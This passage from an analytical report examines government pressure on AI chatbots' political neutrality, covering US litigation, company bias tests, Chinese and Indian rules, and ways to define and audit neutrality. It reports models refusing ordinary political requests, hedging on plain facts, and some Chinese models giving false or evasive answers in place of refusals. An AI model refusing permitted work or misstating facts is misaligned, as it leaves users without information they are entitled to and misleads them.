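Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and ignores the Pentagon's statements about Anthropic's ideology (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

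Lin's ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit decided its case, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The government had already appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), an appeal against the August ruling was also expected.

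### What this means for a dispute about political lean

Trump called Anthropic "woke", but neither court had to decide whether Claude's answers lean left. Both cases concerned speech by Amodei and the company, so the rulings don't settle whether a chatbot's answers are anyone's speech. Lin also did not decide Anthropic's claim of viewpoint discrimination.

Lin's ruling would still help a company that officials punished for its chatbot's politics, because it shows that officials' posts and memos can prove motive, at least when they appear in the punishment itself. Remarks less closely tied to the punishment may not be enough. Lin distinguished her case from a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision about an executive order affecting federal unions. In that case, hostile comments in the talking points accompanying the order didn't prove retaliation, because the government would have issued the order anyway.

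The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would help the government if a company refused a neutrality clause and lost the contract, because the agency could say that it was reacting to the refusal and not to the company's opinions. But a clause about which military operations a customer may carry out differs from one about what a model writes on abortion. The company could argue that the neutrality clause was itself an unconstitutional condition, especially if it covered the public chatbot.

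Training a model to decline political questions changes its behaviour, so under the majority's broad reading of "manipulate", an official might call it a denial of function and therefore a security risk. This would be a stretch for most political chatbots, since the law is about national security, but the developer's good intentions would be no defence under that reading.

### Four things an official might say

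The statements below are invented.

A senator posts: "This chatbot is a left-wing propaganda machine. Cancel your subscription." The post is harsh and may lose the company customers, but it is lawful criticism because the senator is asking the public to act and isn't threatening to use government power.

Suppose a contracting officer writes to an AI company, "Your model took one party's side in our tests. We won't renew unless the version we use is balanced." This threat is probably lawful because it concerns only the version the agency pays for. It still looks coercive on the four factors, since the officer has power over the company and names a consequence.

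The head of a consumer agency might say in a speech, "Companies that secretly slant their chatbots are deceiving customers, and we will take them to court." Officials may warn that they will enforce a valid law, and this warning names no company. But its legality would become doubtful if the agency's theory of deception were weak, or if the speech came just after a chatbot had embarrassed the president and the agency investigated only the company that made it.

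An official investigating a company's privacy practices tells its lawyer over lunch, "The way your chatbot talks about the president isn't helping you. We tend to be reasonable with companies that sort that kind of thing out." This is probably an unlawful threat, even though it is the most polite of the four. The official has power over the company and is offering leniency in return for different speech, as Vullo allegedly did with Lloyd's. Real privacy violations wouldn't change that. But if the company quietly retrained the model, the lawyer's memory might be the only evidence of the threat.

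## What has state pressure done to models so far?

Companies have little reason to announce that they retrained a chatbot after a government threat, so outsiders have to judge from what companies publish and how their models answer. American companies have said that they made their models more balanced. Some of the models have changed, though less than the announcements suggest, and there is very little evidence that official pressure was the reason. In China, where the state demands conformity rather than neutrality, firmer pressure has achieved much more.

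### What the companies announced

The table compares the main announcements with the signing of Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025.

| Date | Company | Announcement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Revised its rules for models to stress "intellectual freedom" | 5 months before |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Began reporting a political bias assessment for each new model | 5 months before |
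| April 2025 | Meta | Said leading models had leaned left and Llama 4 was more balanced | 3 months before |
| July 2025 | xAI | Elon Musk promised to "fix" an answer from Grok | 2 weeks before |
| August 2025 | Meta | Took on a conservative activist as an adviser on AI bias | 2 weeks after |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Published its bias test and said GPT-5 had improved | 11 weeks after |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Published its paired-prompt test | 16 weeks after |
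| June 2026 | Google | Said Gemini gives balanced responses | 11 months after |

Half of these announcements came before the order, but they could still have had a political motive, because the pressure also started earlier. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the House Judiciary Committee demanded documents from AI companies in March. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's February revision came shortly after the change of administration.

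Some of the work began even earlier, while Joe Biden was president. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would try to make the default ChatGPT "as neutral as possible", according to Schaul. Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has trained Claude on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

Meta made the most specific claims. It said that Llama 4 refused under 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and showed a strong political lean half as often. But when Anthropic tested six models that November, Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, and the lowest score for even-handedness. The two companies used different questions, so Meta's figures may be right for its own set, but they are poor evidence of how the model behaves on other questions.

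In August, Meta made Robby Starbuck an adviser to settle a private lawsuit he had brought because its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The lawsuit therefore had at least as much to do with the appointment as the government did.

Stray, Yang and colleagues wrote in the introduction to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) that AI companies "have reacted" to the order by tuning their models against neutrality tests, but they didn't test this claim. It fits the publication of the tests better than the training, some of which began long before the order. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that companies still had no clear way to comply with the order that October, so a company that wanted federal customers had an obvious reason to publish its own score. The companies may also have influenced the government.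 A month after Anthropic's post, Vought's guidance for agencies gave paired political prompts as an example of a test that a seller could report.

### What changed in the models

Brookings made the best-known comparison over time. In 2025 it quizzed seven chatbots with the wording David Rozado had used in 2024 and compared its results with his. It asked each question three times in separate conversations and usually kept the most common answer. It found no evidence that the mainstream chatbots, apart from Grok, had become meaningfully more conservative, and they still leaned left when they did answer.

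But this was an early test. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out only ten weeks after the order, and developers had probably done most of the training for all seven models before the signing. The method also has the usual weakness of quizzes, because the researchers pressed the chatbots up to five times to pick an option.

Grok moved to the right on the Political Compass. The New York Times also put the same political questions to the May and July 2025 versions, and more than half of the answers had shifted right. In one case, a user asked Grok for the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates".

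Grok's shift to the right is the clearest in any major model, but the government probably didn't cause it. Musk owned the company, said publicly what he disliked about Grok, and changed it before Trump signed the order. By then he had also fallen out with the president. The shift was uneven, and the Pew Research Center's quiz still classed Grok as an "establishment liberal".

OpenAI ran the same test on four models, which strengthens its claim of a 30% improvement. But it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, fifteen days after the order, which is too soon for the order to have shaped the training. The earlier models also don't show a steady improvement. OpenAI reported a worse score for o3 than for GPT-4o, although o3 came out almost a year later. Since the score also counts faults such as refusals, it could fall by 30% without any change in the model's political lean.

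Anthropic has the longest series of scores from a single test. In April 2026 it gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same even-handedness score as Opus 4.1, which had come out two weeks after the order. Claude Sonnet 5 later scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The only clear rise came with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic warns that its updates to the test change the results for older models, so small differences between its reports mean little. The scores also started close to the top of the scale, which leaves the test little room to detect an effect.

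The companies' critics can check refusals themselves. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, which asks models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and records when they refuse. Because the passages stay the same, a change in refusals suggests that the company has altered the model or its filters. Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

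The left lean has persisted despite this pressure. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers from models available in early 2026. On average, people on the liberal side of an issue approved of the default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than people on the conservative side did. Grok was the exception. The Washington Post's test in June 2026 also found a left lean in most models. Andrew Hall, who helped write its questions, told Schaul he was surprised that the other models hadn't caught up with Gemini.

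### Why dates don't show causes

If the next version of ChatGPT were much more conservative than the current one, the White House might be responsible, but models have shifted without its help before. Researchers at two Chinese universities gave the Political Compass test to successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released before the White House order, and found that they had moved to the right, according to Gizmodo.

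A model's answers can also change with the news. Sarah Cen and her colleagues collected about 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 US election. Fortune (2025) reported that the traits models associated with each candidate shifted during the campaign, possibly in response to events. Comparing answers from before and after an order is signed could pick up the same kind of drift.

AI Watchman found that GPT-5 began refusing to repeat material about abortion pills in early September 2025, at about the time that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against anyone who mails the pills. OpenAI may have been worried about legal risk. But repeating an encyclopedia article isn't mailing pills, and an unrelated change to a safety filter could have had the same effect. GPT-4.1 had also started refusing much more material about Israel that August, when the war in Gaza was in the news.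 Dai and colleagues offer both cases as leads for further investigation, and the dates alone can't support much more than that.

Companies also have commercial reasons for balance. Hall said that people in his 2025 study preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. Stray and colleagues found a small preference for answers that took the reader's side, but approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower. A company with customers in both parties might well accept slightly lower approval without any official asking it to.

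The best American evidence that state pressure has had an effect concerns access to a model. Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio soon after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained, and explained the withdrawal. No comparable evidence connects an official's demand to a change in how an American model discusses taxes or abortion.

### What China's rules require

China's interim rules for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values", not political neutrality. They ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before the public can use it. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, reported that 611 generative AI services had registered by November 2025.

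Chinese developers also have to test their models' answers. Under a technical standard from February 2024, they must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and show that it refuses at least 95% of a sample. They must write another 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of those. A developer therefore can't satisfy the regulator by making its model avoid politics altogether. American purchasing terms mostly don't limit refusals.

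The Chinese state also checks compliance after release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a campaign that the Cyberspace Administration ran from April to July 2025. The regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. This is the regulator's own account of its success, but it is much more direct than anything available in the United States because it names the companies and what they changed.

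### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from human rights reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

When researchers asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to give shorter answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models whose accuracy the researchers measured. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within that range.

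Some models gave false or evasive answers instead of refusing. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". Such answers give users less warning that something is missing than a refusal does.

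Besides censorship, the gap could reflect a lack of knowledge about these subjects, because Chinese models learn from text that the state has already censored. Pan and Xu therefore asked the same questions in English. Models refused more in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups was also much narrower on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just weaker or more cautious in general.

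The version of ChatGLM tested came out before the rules took effect, so it allows a rough comparison over time. It refused far less often than the later Chinese models. But it also came out of academic research, which might explain the difference, and one model isn't enough to tell. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) avoided some of these problems by comparing each model's responses to requests that differed only in whether the activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity took place in China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to help people organise than requests only to express an opinion, even if the organisers were peaceful and supported the government.

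That pattern is odd for a model that is merely cautious or trained to flatter the government, but it matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were cruder than the censors because they also refused some criticism that had nothing to do with organising anyone. A developer risks punishment for allowing too much and has less reason to worry about blocking too much. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know whether the pattern came from regulation, training data or the developers' own choices.

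The strongest evidence of deliberate compliance comes from filters outside the models. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues sent five Chinese chatbots 80 sensitive questions in three versions of written language and examined the traffic between the chatbots and users' browsers. They found separate filters that blocked questions before the model answered, or blocked answers that the model had already started to write. Sometimes the server had sent a nearly complete answer to the user's computer before an error message replaced it, so the model evidently would have answered if nobody had added a filter.

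Together, this evidence strongly suggests that the Chinese state has changed what chatbots tell people, though no single study proves it. American pressure may not have the same effect, because Chinese developers need approval to release a model at all, whereas an American company that ignores the purchasing rules loses only its federal customers.

### India's advisory

In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist, but it was more evasive when asked the same question about Trump. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said publicly that the answer about Modi broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics.

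On 1 March 2024, a few weeks before a national election, India's technology ministry issued an advisory to online platforms. The ministry told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to make sure their models didn't produce bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. Start-up founders and investors objected strongly, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy technology minister, said within days that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms. The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the permission requirement but kept the warnings about bias and elections, and required companies to label unreliable models.

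Lawyers doubted that either version was legally binding. But Google had already acted on the answer about Modi. This is one of the few cases where a company has said it responded to a political complaint about a particular answer. Google didn't say whether the minister or the public criticism had prompted it to act.

Google also announced on 12 March that Gemini would restrict answers to election questions in India. Neither the advisory nor the minister can have inspired this policy, because Google had announced a similar one in December 2023, before anyone complained about Modi. The minister may have made Google more careful about applying it.

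### Signs of over-correction

A company under pressure to be neutral could overcorrect by refusing more questions, presenting settled facts as matters of opinion, or avoiding whole subjects. Most of the American evidence on refusals suggests that they have become less common. Refusals fell from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 refused paired political requests less often (4.7%) than Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

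Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to be an exception, since it refused far more of Brookings' quiz questions than its predecessor. Brookings suspected that Anthropic had added safeguards. But the model refused only 3% of requests in Anthropic's own test, fewer than Opus 4.1 did. Both results can be true because the quizzes test the model's opinions, while most of the paired prompts in Anthropic's test are requests to write or analyse something for the user. Anthropic may have made Claude more reluctant to give its own opinions but no less willing to help users on either side.

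Models can also become too cautious about facts. Anthropic uses a test in which a short passage mentions, for example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old, and the model has to say which of them was forgetful. Only some of the passages give the answer. On those, Sonnet 4.6 was right 88.1% of the time and Sonnet 5 only 72.4%, almost entirely because Sonnet 5 kept choosing "cannot be determined". Anthropic reported 89.9% for the more recent Mythos 5.1, so this isn't a general trend. Federal pressure is an unlikely cause, since the test is about social stereotypes, and the administration has complained that models are too careful about those. But the result shows that a new model can become less willing to state a plain fact while its scores for political even-handedness stay the same.

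False balance is harder to find in the published tests. In the Washington Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources. Whether to conquer territory is a question of values and law rather than settled fact, so this is not a clear example of false balance, though some people would call it an absurd attempt at balance. Researchers could test for false balance better by asking models whether vaccines cause autism or who won the 2020 election, and checking whether newer models hedge more.

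Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives can't distinguish balance on contested questions from hedging on settled ones. It treats a higher rate as better, and Sonnet 5 mentioned opposing views almost twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. That is an improvement if the subject is tax policy, but the score would also rise if a model added opposing views to a question with a known answer.

There is better evidence that models avoid political subjects, though little of it involves the American order. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, published in April 2025, before the order, compared models' answers to questions about political figures. It found that Gemini's public app refused most often overall, because of its safety filters, and that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian. Some of the refusals it counted were models saying they didn't know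 the person, which isn't necessarily censorship.

Foreign governments may be influencing American models without having asked for anything. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, tested ten commercial models, most of them American. According to Fortune (2026), its researchers sent identical political requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and five with more permissive laws. They worked from Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply, but American models sometimes behaved as if they did. The researchers called this "censorship-by-proxy".

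The requests included flyers and poems criticising the authorities, which are ordinary political speech in most democracies. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* suggests that developers may be spreading these restrictions inadvertently. The models could have learned from text that presents criticism of the Thai king as dangerous or illegal, or a developer could have told them to respect local law without specifying which country's. Either way, a government could affect what a chatbot writes abroad without contacting the developer.

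### What nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have compared each major company's models from before and after the order using the same open-ended political questions, settings and graders. Brookings came closest, but it used quizzes and tested too early to detect much change. The Post's test and the 2025 user ratings use the same questions, but their methods differ too much for the results to show change over time.

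Tests of public models also cannot show whether companies have responded to the purchasing terms by changing only the versions they sell to agencies. The October contract clause gives agencies the right to test those versions, and they could publish the results.

Self-censorship inside the companies is the hardest thing to study. A developer might drop a research project on racial bias, remove a topic from its training examples or tell staff to avoid anything that could annoy the White House, and none of this might show up in a test of political lean. Researchers would need internal messages or employee testimony, just as the Federal Communications Commission needed broadcasters to describe the programmes they had cancelled.

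Some of the lost evidence may be impossible to recover, because companies retire old models and change their filters without notice. But anyone can still download open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 and ask them the same questions, though Meta released both before the order.

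## Can neutrality be defined well enough to enforce?

Researchers comparing models from before and after an order must define a neutral answer before they can tell whether the models became more neutral. Agencies also need a definition when they write contracts. They can define some narrow duties well enough to test, such as requiring a model to write equally good essays for opposing sides. But no definition so far works for every political question, and people with different politics have reasons to prefer different definitions.

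### One question, five definitions

Suppose a user asks: "Should the United States tax companies on their carbon emissions?"

The simplest rule is equal space. Asked about a carbon tax, the model writes one paragraph arguing that it makes polluters pay for the harm they cause, and another of the same length arguing that it raises energy prices and drives industry abroad. The length is easy to check, but somebody has to decide how many sides the debate has. Some environmentalists would rather ban new oil wells, and some conservatives would accept a tax if the government returned the money to households. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of xAI's encyclopedia and its older rival, instead used a definition based on proportional space, which keeps fringe views short. But the proportions could be based on the views of the public, Congress or economists, with very different results.

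Under a midpoint rule, the model would recommend whatever people in the middle of public opinion want, perhaps a small tax. Its answer would depend on how polls are worded, since support for the tax would probably fall if the pollster mentioned fuel prices. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a moderate view is a political position like any other.

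A model could refuse to take a position. If it still explains the arguments, this is much like giving each side equal space. If it says nothing, an official can easily verify that it took no side, but the user learns nothing. Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction favours the stronger side. The United States has no federal carbon tax, so a model's silence on the subject arguably helps those who oppose one.

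Reporting expert consensus would give a more definite answer. In 2019 more than 3,500 American economists signed a statement calling for a carbon tax as the cheapest way to cut emissions on the necessary scale. Users deserve to know that, but economists have no special authority on how much today's drivers should pay to protect people born in 2080. An answer that gave only their recommendation would also favor a policy that Democrats support far more than Republicans.

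The remaining definition depends on how people react to the answer. An answer about the carbon tax is neutral if supporters and opponents of the tax both approve of the answer.

### The balanced approval study

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a definition he called "maximum equal approval" in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), after rejecting some simpler ones. He argued that a machine forbidden to influence anyone's beliefs would have to lie to stop people changing their minds. Accuracy isn't enough either, because a model can mislead people using only true facts. Stray and colleagues later tested his definition in a survey of 7,434 Americans.

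The definition has two parts. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval that an answer gets from each side of an issue. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. Among the answers y on that frontier, the neutral one is

y* = argmin |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

which means the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides. Suppose one answer about the carbon tax scores 0.70 with supporters and 0.50 with opponents, another scores 0.62 and 0.61, and a refusal scores 0.40 with both. (These numbers are invented.) The refusal has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the second answer. That second answer also has a smaller gap than the one-sided answer, so it is the neutral one.

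Stray and colleagues chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans and took 200 questions from Reddit. The questions ranged from neutral to highly charged, and one was "Wouldn't a pollution tax be the best option to mitigate climate change?" Five models answered each question in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, and a balanced one that gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length. All the answers had a limit of about 150 words.

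Each participant stated a position on four issues, then read one answer on each issue without knowing which model wrote it. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The resulting scale runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree".

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues on which it was the most neutral |
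|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Grok's result shows why the definition needs both parts. Its default answers had almost no gap on average, but on nearly every issue some other answer did better with one side and no worse with the other.

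Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is encouraging, though a score of 0.60 is closer to indifference than to agreement. Abortion and healthcare were among the hardest issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the answer that took their side. Across all issues, however, participants rated the fairness of balanced answers at most 2% lower than that of answers on their own side, so people could apparently recognise an answer as fair while liking it less.

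The study also grouped participants by their view on each issue instead of by party. This was sensible because many held a mix of liberal and conservative views, and their opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to whether they leaned left or right overall.

The definition favours the side that is harder to please, which is a serious weakness. Suppose opponents of the carbon tax distrust AI and mark every answer 0.1 lower than they otherwise would. The answer that both sides score equally would then lean further towards the opponents. Researchers who study the news have repeatedly found that committed partisans see balanced coverage as biased against them, so the two sides may well differ in how harshly they mark. If a federal contract depended on the ratings, an organised group could also mark answers down on purpose.

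Someone must also choose which views an answer includes. Stray and colleagues suggest including a view when enough people hold it. If an answer has room for four views, for example, any like-minded group making up at least a quarter of the population would have its view included. This rule would give officials less discretion, but it would also admit a popular falsehood. The survey covered only paid American volunteers reading short answers to other people's questions, so it is uncertain how far the scores apply to long conversations.

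### Approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues accept that people can build fairer models but argue that a fully neutral one is impossible. Answering a political question involves choosing a position, and even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because a developer's intentions are hidden and an answer's effects on users are uncertain. Because answers vary by chance, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer to a particular user.

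Neutrality is hard to define partly because the word has several meanings. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect and thought nobody could achieve all three. A developer might apply the same rules to both sides of the carbon tax debate and not intend to favour either, yet the model's answer might still persuade more people to support the tax. Executive Order 14319's ban on "intentionally" encoding judgments concerns the developer's aim, while the Energy Department's contract clause concerns what the model does.

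Instead of full neutrality, Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Technique | What users get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | It withholds useful information |
| Avoidance | Related facts, such as how a carbon tax works | It can frustrate users or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Somebody must define "reasonable", and answers get long |
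| Output transparency | A one-sided answer with a label | The answer may still persuade people |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer whoever asks | Everyone may get the same slant |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's politics | It reinforces existing beliefs |
| System transparency | A description of the model's overall lean | The lean remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings | Users may be confused or choose unsafe models |

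Two of the techniques in the table, uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality, are near opposites. Under uniform neutrality, a Democrat and a Republican who ask about the carbon tax get the same answer, while under reflective neutrality each gets an answer that suits their politics. If a contract requires a "neutral" model without naming a technique, two sellers could build very different products and both reasonably claim to comply.

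Fisher and colleagues also tested several models, now old, on questions for which they judged one kind of answer to be best. They wanted direct answers to questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69% of these questions. Whether that is a fault depends on whether human rights are a settled matter, which the researchers had decided in advance. They acknowledged that such decisions were subjective, but a regulator would have to make them for every subject it tested.

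### When truth and neutrality conflict

Suppose the user asks instead whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. Scientists have established that it is, but Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to accept this. The "truth-seeking" principle requires the model to say yes, but a strict reading of "ideological neutrality" would require it to present human causes as one opinion among several, because the parties are divided on the question. Equal space would mislead the user here, and balanced approval might too, while reporting expert consensus would give the right answer.

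For the carbon tax, equal space or balanced approval is a better guide than truth-seeking. Truth-seeking requires the model to be accurate about emissions and energy prices, but no fact settles how to weigh today's costs against future harm.

Regulators could avoid much of the conflict by sorting questions before they judge the answers. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) did this at Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, by interviewing senior experts and turning their reasoning into a flowchart with different rules for different types of question. Under these rules, if a user asks for an essay supporting a carbon tax, a one-sided essay is neutral and a refusal is a failure. If the user asks whether the country should adopt the tax, the model must present the options without steering. If the question contains a false premise, the model must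 correct it without overcorrecting or treating weak evidence as equal to strong evidence.

This is the most promising approach to the conflict, but it gives a lot of power to whoever sorts the questions. Fisher and colleagues list the cause of climate change among the questions that a fixed decision tree would struggle with. The current administration might not treat it as settled, since its AI Action Plan called for removing references to climate change from the government's framework for managing AI risks. Many questions also mix facts and values. The Reddit user who asked whether a pollution tax was the "best option" could have meant the cheapest, the fairest or the one most likely to pass Congress.

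Stray and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving purely factual questions out of their survey. They expect that people will object to misleading arguments, and that seeking approval from both sides would therefore push models towards accuracy. They haven't tested this, and it seems doubtful when most people on one side believe a falsehood.

*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure truth-seeking without deciding what is true. The study asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, describing the user as one of 100 different Americans, and measured how similar the facts were across users. Scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, and Grok 4 was the most consistent. A test like this can catch a model that tells a coal miner and a climate activist different things, but it can't establish whether a model is truthful, because one that told everybody the same falsehood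 would also score very well.

### The centre moves

The political centre can move while a model stays the same. In 2008 both main US presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, proposed making companies pay for their emissions through tradable permits. A chatbot that supported a price on carbon that year would have agreed with both candidates, but the same answer today would put it closer to the Democrats. If neutrality means the midpoint between the parties, a developer would have to retrain its model when one party changes its position. A party could also shift the required answer in its own favour by taking a more extreme position.

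The political centre also differs between countries. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991 under governments of the left and the right, so support for the tax places a model further left in Washington than in Stockholm. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test before Sweden's election this autumn. Researchers had six models carry out 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, especially on migration, crime and gender. American tests had placed most leading models left of centre, though the comparison is rough because the tests differ. A model can't be in the centre of both countries on issues where the two centres are far apart.

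The language of the question matters as well. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each neutral passage fell between the model's own two one-sided versions. Differences between prompts for the same model, language and topic, mostly in their wording, accounted for 88% of the variation. Language explained about five times as much of the remaining variation as the choice of model did. The effect of language varied by topic, so a developer couldn't fix it with a single correction for each language. Some of the effect may come from the translations, since all the models received the same translated prompts.

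A government that tested a model only in English would know little about the answers Spanish-speaking users get. It would also need to ask each question in many wordings to get a reliable result.

### Official tests

If the government tests models itself, officials decide what counts as neutral. They choose the questions, the grader and the passing score, and each choice can change the result. Amayuelas and colleagues had three AI graders judge the same pairs of answers for even-handedness, and the share that passed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the grader. With a passing score of 90%, the choice of grader could decide whether a company won a contract.

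A written definition may not fix this. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* gave its AI judges an eight-part definition of neutrality. The judges then rated a sample of articles without the definition and gave exactly the same rating 86% of the time. They may already have shared the paper's idea of neutrality, but they may also have relied on their own and paid little attention to the definition.

If officials publish the test questions, companies can train their models to pass, but if officials keep them secret, a company that fails can't check whether the test was fair. A company whose neutral model fails may lose its federal business, and its competitors may respond by making their models more evasive. The opposite error gives a slanted model the government's approval.

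*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that terms like "political bias" are so open to dispute that contracts become a tool for disciplining developers. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the White House guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves. Both criticisms are reasonable, because vague terms allow an unfriendly official to punish a company and a friendly one to accept the company's own assurances.

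### Outside audits

An independent auditor could take over the grading. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* argues that the government can set ground rules but shouldn't judge individual answers, and that auditors should be independent of the state and the companies. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* makes a similar case for public-interest oversight. Forum AI would benefit from more demand for audits, but it has published evidence on how well its method works.

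Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts separately judge about 160 answers. The experts' agreement on whether an answer was neutral scored 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement on which way the biased answers leaned scored 0.65, slightly below the team's minimum of 0.67. An automated judge matched the experts' final verdicts on neutrality fairly well, scoring 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed faults and false alarms.

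These results are good enough for comparing products or finding faults, but they are weaker grounds for ending a contract, because two trained experts using the same rules still disagreed about some answers. Goldfarb and colleagues also acknowledge that expert consensus isn't the same as truth, and that a different panel might have set different standards.

Forum AI publishes its standards but keeps its test questions secret and plans to replace about a third of them between rounds, which makes it harder for companies to train on the test. Companies might instead look for a lenient auditor, especially if they pay for the audit. One auditor's mistake would do limited damage if others could publish different findings, but it would matter as much as an official's mistake if agencies accepted only that auditor's verdict.

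### Published prompts and rules

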